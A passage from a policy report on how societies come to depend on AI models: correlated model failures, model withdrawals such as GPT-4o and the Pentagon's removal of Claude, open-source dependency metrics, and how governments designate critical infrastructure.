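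The correlations between pairs of models would predict a β of only about 2 per cent, so an assessor who compares models two at a time can badly underestimate how often they all fail together. The measured β is uncertain because it rests on only 17 such problems (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent). A wrong answer key would also look like a universal failure, and Manrique and colleagues traced some of their own hardest questions to missing documents and one to a misprint.

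A more basic objection to this line of research is that models may miss the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both miss the hardest questions in an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so their method would also class questions as hard if all the models missed them because of a shared blind spot. They conclude that the data cannot yet settle which explanation is right.

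The operator ends up with the same misfiled tickets whatever the cause, but the choice of fallback depends on why the models misfiled them. A clerk has a good chance of catching mistakes that come from a blind spot the models share, but may also misfile a ticket that is hard for everybody.

Buying a second model from another company seems to be a weak precaution. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, using a different model helped, but getting it from a different vendor made no further difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one (which anybody can download and run). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also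 found that a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was checking than a checker from the same family did.

Testing candidate models is a better guide to whether they will fail together than reading their labels. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their free-form answers compressed together, a rough gauge of whether similar processes had produced them. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much correlated failure as the pairs that differed least. The method is new, and Tieman and Markou have not yet shown that choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

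The operator might do just as well with a cruder check, such as software that puts every ticket about an emergency line first, whatever urgency score the model gives it. That rule will be wrong about some tickets, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same ones a language model gets wrong. A clerk could also check fifty random tickets a day. Nearly all the evidence on shared errors comes from tests and simulations, probably in part because each organisation sees only its own mistakes. The operator is unlikely to learn that its rivals' tools misfiled the same fault unless somebody compares their records.

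### Withdrawal

An outage ends when engineers fix it. Withdrawal lasts, and it can follow from a business decision, a legal order or a quarrel.

GPT-4o provides a small example. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had built routines around GPT-4o and others because they had grown attached to its manner. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it soon did. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it gave two weeks' notice and said that 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

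These users had lost very little by most technical measures, since a newer and generally more capable model was available in the same interface at no extra cost. Some still wanted the old model back, which suggests that an assessor can't judge from benchmark scores whether one model can replace another. But software that used GPT-4o through the API kept working in August 2025, so whether a person or program lost the model depended on how they accessed it.

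### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense went through a far larger withdrawal in 2026. In late 2024 Anthropic had become the first AI company to pass the department's checks for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reported that until shortly before March 2026 Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and that the military relied on it heavily. Staff used Anthropic's model, Claude, to summarize large amounts of raw intelligence, and it was also part of Palantir's data platform, the Maven Smart System. Claude could not launch a weapon, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than a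 free-roaming agent.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official who raised the possibility of ending the partnership but said there would have to be "an orderly replacement".

After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February, a label the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave the Pentagon up to six months, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. US strikes on Iran began that weekend, and CBS's sources said the military used Claude in them. Although the government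 had called Claude a security risk, it kept using it in a war, presumably because it had no replacement ready.

In March, an internal memo set a 180-day limit for removing Claude. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, mentions the memo in a summary of BBC reporting and gives the end of August as the target.

Several people expected the Pentagon's move away from Claude to be slow and difficult. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that even starting to move away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple. The magazine estimated that the swap itself would take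 minutes but expected most of the work to come afterwards. Staff would have to disconnect Claude from one piece of software at a time, and the replacement would need security approval before it could be used on a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Kahn also worried about people switching to a new model. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which of its answers need checking, but may keep looking for Claude's mistakes in the new model and miss different ones. She expected this risk to be highest soon after the switch, and the transition as a whole to be hardest for the keenest users, who had built the most customised ways of working.

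The effects also reached suppliers. An investor in defence startups told CNBC that ten of their firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified systems.

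The department missed the August target. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said it had been a mistake to rely solely on one model, whoever made it. Vincent (2026) reported these remarks in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

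According to 吳's summary, several of the BBC's sources said instead that Claude was still in use for intelligence work until early October, including for operations against Iran. If that work ran through Maven, either Michael was wrong or some use of Claude there had continued after the official move. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had then confirmed it had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the same story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude and puts it at about two months, though the dates suggest closer to five weeks. Counting from Hegseth's announcement, removal took a little over seven months.

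A former defence official told the BBC that removing such deeply integrated tools would be painful, but Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, also reports the claim that the ability to switch models has been driving Palantir's commercial growth, so Sankar had a commercial reason to describe the switch as painless. Michael, who had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, had different reasons to say that the move had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models.

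Both sides may be largely right. Sankar was describing the result, while the people who expected trouble were mostly describing the work of switching models. Operations could have continued smoothly while technicians spent months on approvals and connections, because Claude was still running. None of these people gave figures for how quickly or accurately analysts worked before, during and after the change, so "no operational impact" remains an assertion. The case is good evidence of how long a large organisation takes to switch models, but poor evidence of what it loses when a model is withdrawn, since the Pentagon never had to manage for long without either Claude or a replacement.

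Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported in August that a federal judge in California had found Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk to be unlawful retaliation. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority cited the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

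### Chinese models in American companies

A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer has an outage, updates the model or stops offering it. A government can still order the company to stop using it.

Two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives have proposed a partial ban of this sort. In a report dated 20 November 2026, they criticise American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for adopting Chinese open-weight models. They recommend barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

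The chairs want companies to stop adopting these models now, which gives them a reason to stress how hard removal would be later. The Pentagon's seven months is weak evidence against them, because the Pentagon was one organisation with a deadline and several American suppliers eager for the work. A ban would involve many companies, some of which may not know which model is inside a product they have bought. The last of them could plausibly take "years" to finish, but that estimate is probably too long for a typical firm that knows where its models are.

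### Swapping the model and restoring the work

Replacing a model involves at least two timescales. Installing another model can take minutes, as it did in principle at the Pentagon. Restoring the work takes as long as the slowest of the surrounding tasks, such as getting security approval, reconnecting other software, rewriting instructions that suited the old model, and learning where the new one goes wrong. A rule-maker who asks a company how quickly it could replace a model is likely to hear the installation time, because engineers know it and it is reassuring, but the harm depends mostly on how long it takes to restore the work.

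Suppose the ticket tool's provider withdraws its model without warning. The operator connects a replacement that afternoon, then spends ten days checking it against old tickets and matching its categories to those in the scheduling software. Until the operator finishes, 1,700 tickets a day go unsorted, so the backlog reaches 17,000. An assessor who had written "replacement available within a day" would have expected a backlog of 1,700. With ten days' notice, the operator could run the same checks while the old model kept sorting, and avoid the backlog.

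## Measuring dependence: methods from open-source software

The telecoms operator can work out how many tickets would go unsorted without its tool. A regulator could not calculate this kind of figure for every AI system in a country, so it needs an easier way to find the few systems that warrant the work. Programmers have faced a similar problem for years with open-source software, which anyone can read, copy and build on for free. Much of it comes in packages, ready-made pieces of code that other programmers add to their own work, and most packages are available from public registries.

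### Direct and transitive dependents

A dependency graph shows each package as a point, with an arrow to every package it uses. Suppose the operator's scheduling software uses a calendar package, which in turn uses a package that formats dates. The scheduling software is a direct dependent of the calendar package and a transitive, or indirect, dependent of the date formatter. A fault in the formatter could stop engineers getting their schedules, even though nobody at the operator chose it or has heard of it.

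The formatter's maintainer, often a volunteer, probably hasn't heard of the operator either. The calendar package is in the registry, but the scheduling software is private. Even public links can be hard to follow. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, noted that npm, the main registry for JavaScript, showed how many direct dependents a package had but nothing about transitive links. Some programmers also copy code straight into their own projects, which records no dependency. Because the code is free, the maintainer has no invoices that would identify its users.

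A package can therefore gain dependents without its maintainer doing anything. If 5,000 more projects adopt the calendar package, the date formatter gains 5,000 transitive dependents, even though its code hasn't changed and the calendar package is still its only direct dependent.

### Left-pad, Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Left-pad was a tiny JavaScript package that added spaces or zeros to the left of text. In March 2016 its author, Azer Koçulu, removed it and 272 other packages from npm after a dispute over the name of one of them. Projects that needed left-pad began to fail hundreds of times a minute, followed by projects that depended on those projects. According to npm's account, another programmer published a functionally identical replacement within ten minutes, but it was version 1.0.0, and a package further up the chain required exactly version 0.0.3. The failures lasted two and a half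 hours, until npm restored the original from a backup.

The npm registry's public data already included the dependencies that made left-pad important, but npm let authors remove a package without checking whether other packages needed it. After the left-pad incident, npm promised to make such removals harder.

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a package that encrypts traffic for much of the web. An attacker could make a server send back scraps of its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. People who ran web servers knew OpenSSL was important, but far fewer knew how little support it had. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for the project, wrote shortly after the disclosure that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Even a perfect count of OpenSSL's dependents would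 not have revealed this. An assessor needs to know about neglect as well as dependence, because neglect makes a failure more likely and dependence makes it more harmful.

Log4Shell was a flaw in log4j, a package that records what Java programs are doing. Anyone who could get a program to record a specially written message could take control of the server. After the flaw became public in December 2021, a US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated. The board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) ranks log4j as only the 252nd most downloaded component, with 28.6 million downloads in the three months before the flaw became public. Almost 7,000 open-source projects listed log4j as a dependency. Researchers had been describing the dangers of the Java feature behind the flaw since 2015.

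People knew log4j was popular, and specialists knew the feature was risky, but organisations did not know where log4j was in their own systems. Google (2021) counted 35,863 affected packages in the main public store of Java code, more than 8 per cent of the total. Only around 7,000 of the affected packages used log4j directly. The count was too high because it included packages that used only a harmless part of log4j, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that Google later corrected it. Still, most affected packages depended on log4j indirectly, through several layers of other packages. Dark Reading's *The Log4j Flaw Will Take Years to Be Fully Addressed* (2021) reported that fixing over 80 per cent of them required different project teams to coordinate.

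One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Some organisations had software bills of materials (lists of a program's components), but none that the Board consulted had used one to find log4j. The lists varied in format and often lacked version numbers. The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. As of July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. Much of the damage it could document was the work of searching and patching.

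### Counting dependents and measuring centrality

The simplest measure of dependence on a package is its number of reverse dependencies, the packages that depend on it. Zimmermann and colleagues call the full set of direct and transitive dependents a package's reach. They reconstructed npm's dependency graph up to April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages and about 4.5 million links.

An average package had 1.3 direct dependencies in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018. Dependencies often have their own dependencies, so this small increase compounded, and by 2018 anyone who installed an average package was also trusting about 80 others. The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, up to a quarter of the registry. Twenty maintainers could together affect more than half of it.

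Zimmermann and colleagues also put the average reach at about 230 packages. Within a single dependency graph, that figure should equal the average number of packages each package relies on, because every dependency adds one to both totals. They give the second average as 80, so the two presumably cover different sets of packages. Such figures are safer to compare within a study than between studies.

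A raw count treats a dependent that nobody uses the same as one that half the registry needs. Measures of centrality try to correct this by looking at a package's position in the whole graph. The best known is PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages:

PageRank of p = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ (PageRank of q ÷ number of q's direct dependencies)

The sum runs over every package q that directly depends on p. N is the number of packages, and d is a constant, usually 0.85, that controls how much of a score passes along the arrows. Each package passes most of its score to the packages it directly depends on, divided among them. The date formatter can therefore rank highly even if the calendar package is its only direct dependent, as long as the calendar package is important.

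A newer study, *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026), covers PyPI, the main registry for Python. It uses a February 2026 snapshot of 718,750 packages and about 2.07 million dependency links. Each package had a score from 0 to 10 for how actively people had recently maintained it, and the study simulated raising that score to 10 or cutting it to 0. A package's impact was the change in its score multiplied by the number of packages that rely on it, including itself. About 80 per cent of the total impact came from 730 packages, or 0.1 per cent of the registry, and 311 of those had only one maintainer.

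The list depends heavily on the measure. Only 425 of those 730 packages were also among the top 730 by PageRank. Across the registry, the rank correlation between PageRank and download counts was only 0.31 (1 would mean identical rankings). PageRank was slightly better at finding the packages whose neglect would spread furthest, and Tsakpinis and colleagues' measure was better at finding those where extra maintenance would help most. But their model gives every dependent equal weight, so a bank's payment software counts as much as an abandoned student project.

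Graphs are more convincing for tracing a shared fault. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) checked 1,077,946 npm packages against databases of known flaws and found at least one flaw in the dependency networks of 21.6 per cent of them. An assessor who learns of a new flaw can follow the graph's arrows to everyone it might affect, then ask what each of them would lose.

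### The criticality score

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, tries to summarise a project's importance in one number between 0 and 1. Its formula, which the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* also uses, is:

C = (1 ÷ Σαᵢ) × Σ [αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) ÷ log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))]

C is the score, Sᵢ is the project's value on signal i, such as its number of contributors, and αᵢ is the weight of that signal. Tᵢ is a threshold at which the signal contributes its full weight. Because of the logarithms, an increase from 10 contributors to 100 counts for roughly as much as one from 100 to 1,000.

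OpenSSF's *criticality score* page lists the default weights and uses Kubernetes, a popular system for running software across many servers, as a worked example. The table compares Kubernetes with a made-up 20-year-old library that reads a file format that no longer changes. Each "points" column shows a signal's weight multiplied by its ratio of logarithms.

| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Kubernetes | Points | Quiet library | Points |
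|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 87 | 0.934 | 240 | 1.000 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 24 | −0.671 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 3,999 | 1.948 | 3 | 0.326 |
| Contributors' organisations | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.747 | 1 | 0.289 |
| Code changes per week | 1 | 1,000 | 97.2 | 0.664 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 | 70 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3,062 | 0.471 | 0 | 0 |
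| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,395 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 5.5 | 0.675 | 0 | 0 |
| "Dependents" | 2 | 500,000 | 454,393 | 1.985 | 30 | 0.523 |
| **Total** | **8.5** | | | **8.424** | | **1.467** |

For the last signal, Kubernetes gets log(454,394) ÷ log(500,001) = 0.993, and multiplying by the weight of 2 gives 1.985 points. Its overall score is 8.424 ÷ 8.5, or 0.991, and the quiet library's is 1.467 ÷ 8.5, or 0.173.

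Nine of the ten signals measure age or activity. The tenth, "dependents", counts how often other programmers mention the project in notes on their code changes, a workaround for languages such as C that have no common registry. The quiet library could be inside every mobile phone and still score 0.173. It also loses points because it hasn't been updated in two years, although a library for a file format that no longer changes may not need updates. *the mismeasure of open source* (2026) makes this objection to activity measures in general and adds that coding agents can now make an abandoned project look active.

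### A decade of hindsight

An older scheme shows how such scores fare over time. The Linux Foundation (2015) launched a census of open-source projects in response to the Heartbleed security flaw, hoping to find projects that were both critical and short of support. *revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026) compares its results with what happened next. The census scored the risk of 428 packages from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Scores could reach 13, with up to 5 points for having no contributors in the past year. The top entry was libexpat, whose maintenance had almost stopped. It later had a long series of security flaws, received funding and is now actively maintained, roughly the outcome the census was meant to encourage.

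The compression package xz-utils scored only 6 and ranked 254th, even though a reviewer had called it "Vital" in the comments. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a contributor had planted a backdoor in xz-utils after spending years winning its maintainer's trust. If anything, the attacker's arrival had made the project look healthier by giving it a second active contributor. OpenSSF's *Census I Whitepaper* page lists xz-utils among the "riskiest" software the census found, which seems inconsistent with its rank in the bottom half of the list.

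Other packages never got a score because the census's selection method excluded them. These included log4j and sudo, a tool that controls administrator access on Linux machines. Researchers later found serious flaws in both. An assessor who looks only at the ranking cannot tell a low-risk package from one that nobody considered.

In *Census II* (2022) and *Census III* (2024), researchers at Harvard and the Linux Foundation tried to get around the limits of public data by using records from firms that scan companies' private software for open-source components. They ranked packages by how often each appeared. The 2024 edition drew on more than 12 million observations from over 10,000 companies. This method captures dependents like the operator's scheduling software, which no registry lists, but it still only counts use, and it covers only companies that pay for scanning. The researchers ranked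 npm packages separately because JavaScript programmers use so many small packages that these would otherwise have dominated the ranking.

### Many dependents, or vital ones

Two kinds of package can test whether any of these counts measure dependence. The first kind has many dependents but is easy to rewrite, like left-pad, which any programmer could reproduce in minutes. Its removal caused an afternoon of failed installations, far less damage than its number of dependents suggested. But the outage lasted fifteen times as long as it took to publish a substitute. How easily people can replace a package depends on how they have connected to it as well as how hard it is to write.

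The second kind has few dependents but does something vital. Sometimes the records miss dependents that exist. *the mismeasure of open source* describes a C compression library with perhaps a few dozen recorded dependents, although every browser and database engine contains a copy. Its author, who supplies data to several scoring projects, complains that they routinely treat missing information as zero. The file-transfer tool curl has something like 20 billion installations, but a dashboard once showed only 10,467 downloads for a year because most of the ways people obtain it report no figures.

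Better records would fix that, but they would not help with a package that really does have only one important user. OpenSSF (2022) acknowledges that many users rely on niche projects with small user bases. Suppose 20,000 projects use a text-padding package, and each would lose 15 minutes of a programmer's time if it disappeared. The total is 5,000 hours, which is expensive but mostly an annoyance. Another package has a single dependent, the software that sends out ambulances in one region. Without it, dispatchers can handle 500 of the day's 800 calls by hand, and the other 300 callers wait. A count of dependents scores the first package 20,000 times higher than the second.

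The reason is simple to write down. If ℓⱼ is what dependent j loses when a component fails, after using whatever alternatives it has, then:

withdrawal loss = Σ ℓⱼ, while number of dependents = Σ 1

Counting dependents sets every ℓⱼ to one. The count does not measure severity, since an ambulance service adds as much as a hobby website, or substitutability, since a dependent with a ready fallback adds as much as one without. PageRank changes the weights but bases them on the shape of the graph, which does not measure severity or substitutability either. A count can still help to draw up a shortlist, as long as software that an ambulance service depends on can be added another way.

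Counts also become less reliable when a rule depends on them. Soon after left-pad, npm announced limits on removing packages that others needed. Within days, some users had published packages that depended on everything in the registry, so that every package had at least one dependent. npm said in *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) that these did not count as valid dependents and that it was removing them. An AI provider that wanted to stay in a low risk tier would instead want its product to look less relied upon, and might achieve this just by not collecting the figures.

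### Mapping AI models

Researchers have begun to draw similar graphs for AI. *Ecosystem Graphs*, from Stanford (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023), documents how datasets, models and applications depend on one another. By March 2023 its public map had 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 links between them. One link recorded that Microsoft's search engine Bing relied on GPT-4. A regulator would want to see links like that, but somebody had to find and enter each one, and a map of 70 applications could only be a sample.

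Automatic records exist for open-weight models, many of which developers share on the website Hugging Face. A developer often takes somebody else's model, trains it further, which is called fine-tuning, and uploads the result with a note of its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used such information to study family trees among 1.86 million models and found that the trees varied widely in size and structure. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot with about 3.02 million links between parents and children. The links covered fine-tuned models, merged models, small add-ons called adapters, and quantized versions, which use less precise numbers to save memory.

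These links differ in meaning from dependencies between software packages. If the developer of a parent model withdraws it, a fine-tuned child usually keeps working because it has its own copy of the numbers that make up the model. An adapter, however, stops working if its users have not kept the parent. A child can also inherit its parent's blind spots, so family trees are useful for finding shared errors but not much help in identifying who would suffer in an outage. They also count a forgotten experiment the same as a model running in a hospital, because they do not record whether anyone uses a model.

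When uploaders don't name a model's parent, researchers can try to infer it. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) probed descendants of the Llama and Qwen models with 50 prompts from each of six datasets and used the answers to help establish their ancestry. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tried to recover whole trees, but tested its method on only five, four with seven models and one with nine. Those tests are too small to justify relying on the method yet for a family of thousands.

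### Reliance that leaves no public record

The gap in measurement is widest where an outage would cause harm soonest. A program that reaches a model through an API stops as soon as the service does, but the connection may consist of a web address, a password and a model name in a private settings file, which no registry records. *When the Model Retires* found some of these connections in open-source applications, but banks and telecoms operators do not normally publish their code. Even a public list of a program's packages may show only that the program can contact a certain AI company, not which model it uses or whether that model drafts the staff newsletter or decides which faults engineers repair first.

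An organisation may also depend on a model through another vendor's product. The Pentagon used Claude partly inside Palantir's software, and a smaller organisation might not know which model its supplier had chosen. The supplier can also change models without telling its customers, so a map of dependencies may be out of date within a couple of months.

Three parties each hold part of the information about the ticket tool. The model's developer can see how many requests arrive from the tool's provider, but not necessarily which customers they come from or what would happen if they went unanswered. The tool's provider knows its customers and which model it uses. The operator knows that it has 3 clerks left and that some of the tickets concern emergency lines. All three have commercial reasons to keep their information confidential, and in most industries nobody is responsible for combining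 it. The EU financial sector is a partial exception, because firms there must keep registers of their technology suppliers.

If a regulator asked the model's developer for its most important customers, the developer would probably list its biggest ones. The operator's 2,000 tickets a day would be a small part of the traffic from the tool's provider, much like 2,000 product reviews from an online shop. The regulator would learn that 1,700 of those tickets would go unsorted in an outage only by asking the operator.

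## How sectors and services come to be designated critical infrastructure

Long before AI, governments had to identify the power stations, ports and telephone networks whose loss would most harm their countries. They record these judgments through designation, a formal decision by a public authority that a named supplier, asset or sector is critical. Designation may impose binding duties or only bring offers of advice and help. Some services were designated only years after people came to rely on them.

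### Tests based on the effects of loss

Congress adopted the US definition of critical infrastructure in October 2001, weeks after the 9/11 attacks, and it is still law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The UK has no equivalent statute, and ministers use a policy definition published by NPSA, the government's protective security authority. In December 2022 the EU adopted two directives, one on the resilience of critical entities and one on cybersecurity (NIS2), which member states had to write into national law. Australia relies on its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018.

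| | What makes something critical | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety | In force |
| EU, Critical Entities Resilience Directive | It provides an essential service that an incident would significantly disrupt | In force. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities |
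| EU, NIS2 | It is a medium-sized or large organisation in a listed sector, or a smaller one whose disruption would do serious harm | In force. The Commission proposed amendments in January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Its loss or compromise could badly damage essential services, national security or the functioning of the state | In use as policy. A bill to extend binding duties is still before Parliament |
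| Australia | It belongs to a listed class of assets, or a minister judges it critical to the country's stability, defence or security | In force, with amendments in 2024 |

These tests mostly depend on what would happen if the country lost the thing in question. What its builders meant it for is irrelevant, so a service can become critical without any change of purpose. (The EU's AI Act borrows the resilience directive's definition of critical infrastructure, but applies it to what a provider intends a system to do.)

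The resilience directive comes closest to measuring withdrawal loss. When national authorities judge how disruptive an incident would be, they must consider the number of users, how far other sectors depend on the service, the provider's market share, the likely severity and duration of the harm, and whether there are other ways to provide the service.

Outsiders can easily misjudge what alternatives are available. In the Second World War, Allied planners looked for the few industrial sites whose destruction would cripple the Axis economies. According to the Congressional Research Service, they had persistent trouble identifying these sites, and enemy industry often coped even when the bombers hit their targets.

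Judging consequences case by case is slow, so rule-makers often use size instead. NIS2 generally covers organisations with at least 50 employees or €10 million in turnover and assets, as well as some smaller ones, such as the only provider of an essential service in a country. A proposed US rule on reporting cyber incidents would also cover many organisations based on their staff numbers or revenue. US officials argue that attacks on larger organisations are more likely and do more damage. That may be true on average, but an organisation's size, like a chatbot's user count, is an imperfect measure of the consequences of failure.

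### Listing sectors, functions or named systems

A government with a test of criticality still has to decide what to apply it to. The United States lists 16 critical sectors, each with a responsible federal agency. The Cabinet Office describes the UK's model as "sector-led", with a lead department for each sector. Such lists make it clear which officials are in charge, but they change slowly and don't show which parts of a sector matter most. The operator of the ticket tool was already in a listed sector, telecoms, when it bought the tool, and a list of sectors would not show that 17 of its clerks had since left.

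In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a different kind of list. Its 55 National Critical Functions are jobs the country needs done, such as conducting elections and providing positioning, navigation and timing services. CISA's definition covers "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction", which is broader than the "incapacity or destruction" in the 2001 statute, so it can apply to a system that is still running but gives wrong answers, as a model might after a bad update.

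Analysts can start from a function and work backwards to whatever it relies on. If the function is carrying emergency calls, they might go from the phone lines to the engineers who repair them, then to the tool that alerts those engineers to faults. The UK government has developed a similar exercise, the Criticalities Process, with a database for exploring the results. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer* explains that infrastructure has become more interdependent and its risks harder for government to understand.

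The narrowest method is to name individual systems. Australia has done this since 2022 with its Systems of National Significance. Before giving this status to a critical infrastructure asset, a minister must consider its known interdependencies with other critical assets and how a serious incident there would affect the country. The declarations are confidential. Once an asset is declared, the government can require its owner to prepare an incident response plan, run cybersecurity exercises, assess vulnerabilities or supply technical information about the system.

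Designating systems as critical works only if someone chooses them well. The US National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. Government inspectors found no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets.

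Congress then required a shorter, classified list. By May 2021 it had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top category. Officials chose assets by their potential, if lost, to cause deaths, economic loss, long evacuations or damage to national security, which is much closer to measuring the effects of loss. But some states did not take part, in several cases because they lacked the expertise to model what a failure would do. CISA and others told government auditors that the results were of little use.

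In April 2024 President Biden ordered another attempt at a list, in a memorandum that replaced the previous national policy, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. He directed CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organisations whose disruption could cause cascading national harm. This list is also non-public, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *CISA in the drivers seat over critical infrastructure*. Secrecy keeps the list from attackers, but it also prevents customers from checking whether their suppliers are on it.

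Of the three methods, function tracing is the most likely to reveal dependence that grew after the list was made, but only if analysts repeat it, because a map from the ticket tool's first month would show 20 clerks who could take over. Naming a system is a better way to attach duties to it, but the minister must already know about the dependence.

A fixed review date helps with either method. EU countries must review their lists of critical entities at least every four years and their NIS2 lists at least every two. The ticket tool became critical in three years, so the whole change could have happened between two four-yearly reviews.

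Reviews that only add names to the list create a different problem. An issue brief from Threat Beat (2025) argues that the United States has applied the term "critical infrastructure" so broadly over thirty years that it no longer helps to set priorities. The argument applies to sensible additions as well as to petting zoos. If officials add ten systems a year and never remove any, the same inspectors have less time for each.

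### American election systems

Counting votes was vital long before computers. After the disputed US presidential election of 2000, Congress paid states to replace punch-card machines and required them to keep computerised statewide voter lists. Election offices still did the same job, but they now relied on databases and machines that an attacker could reach or tamper with.

The federal government recognized election systems as critical infrastructure much later. In the summer of 2016, Russian hackers broke into the Illinois voter registration system. That August, Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, raised the idea of designating election systems, and many state officials objected because they feared a federal takeover of elections. Johnson went ahead on 6 January 2017, two months after the presidential election, and made election systems a subsector of the existing government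 facilities sector. US intelligence agencies published their report on Russian interference the same day.

The designation gave election offices priority when they asked the department for help, such as scans for weaknesses in their systems. It also led to a council in which federal, state and local officials could coordinate, and in 2018 to a centre for sharing information about threats. The designation did not create binding security standards. Participation was voluntary, which helped win over some sceptics.

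A later administration could therefore withdraw much of the support without removing the designation. In early 2025 CISA stopped funding the election centre. In March the Department of Homeland Security ended the arrangements that had let government and industry in all sectors discuss infrastructure risks in confidence since 2006. President Trump also ordered a shift of responsibility towards states and local governments. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could replace one national system with various local ones. A supplier that every state uses a little might then look unimportant in each state.

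A label can also come to have legal effects it wasn't meant to have. In March 2020 CISA issued advice on which workers were essential to critical infrastructure, to help states decide who could go to work during the pandemic. The advice was not binding, but some states wrote it into their closure rules, so a federal advisory list could determine whether a workplace stayed open.

### British data centres

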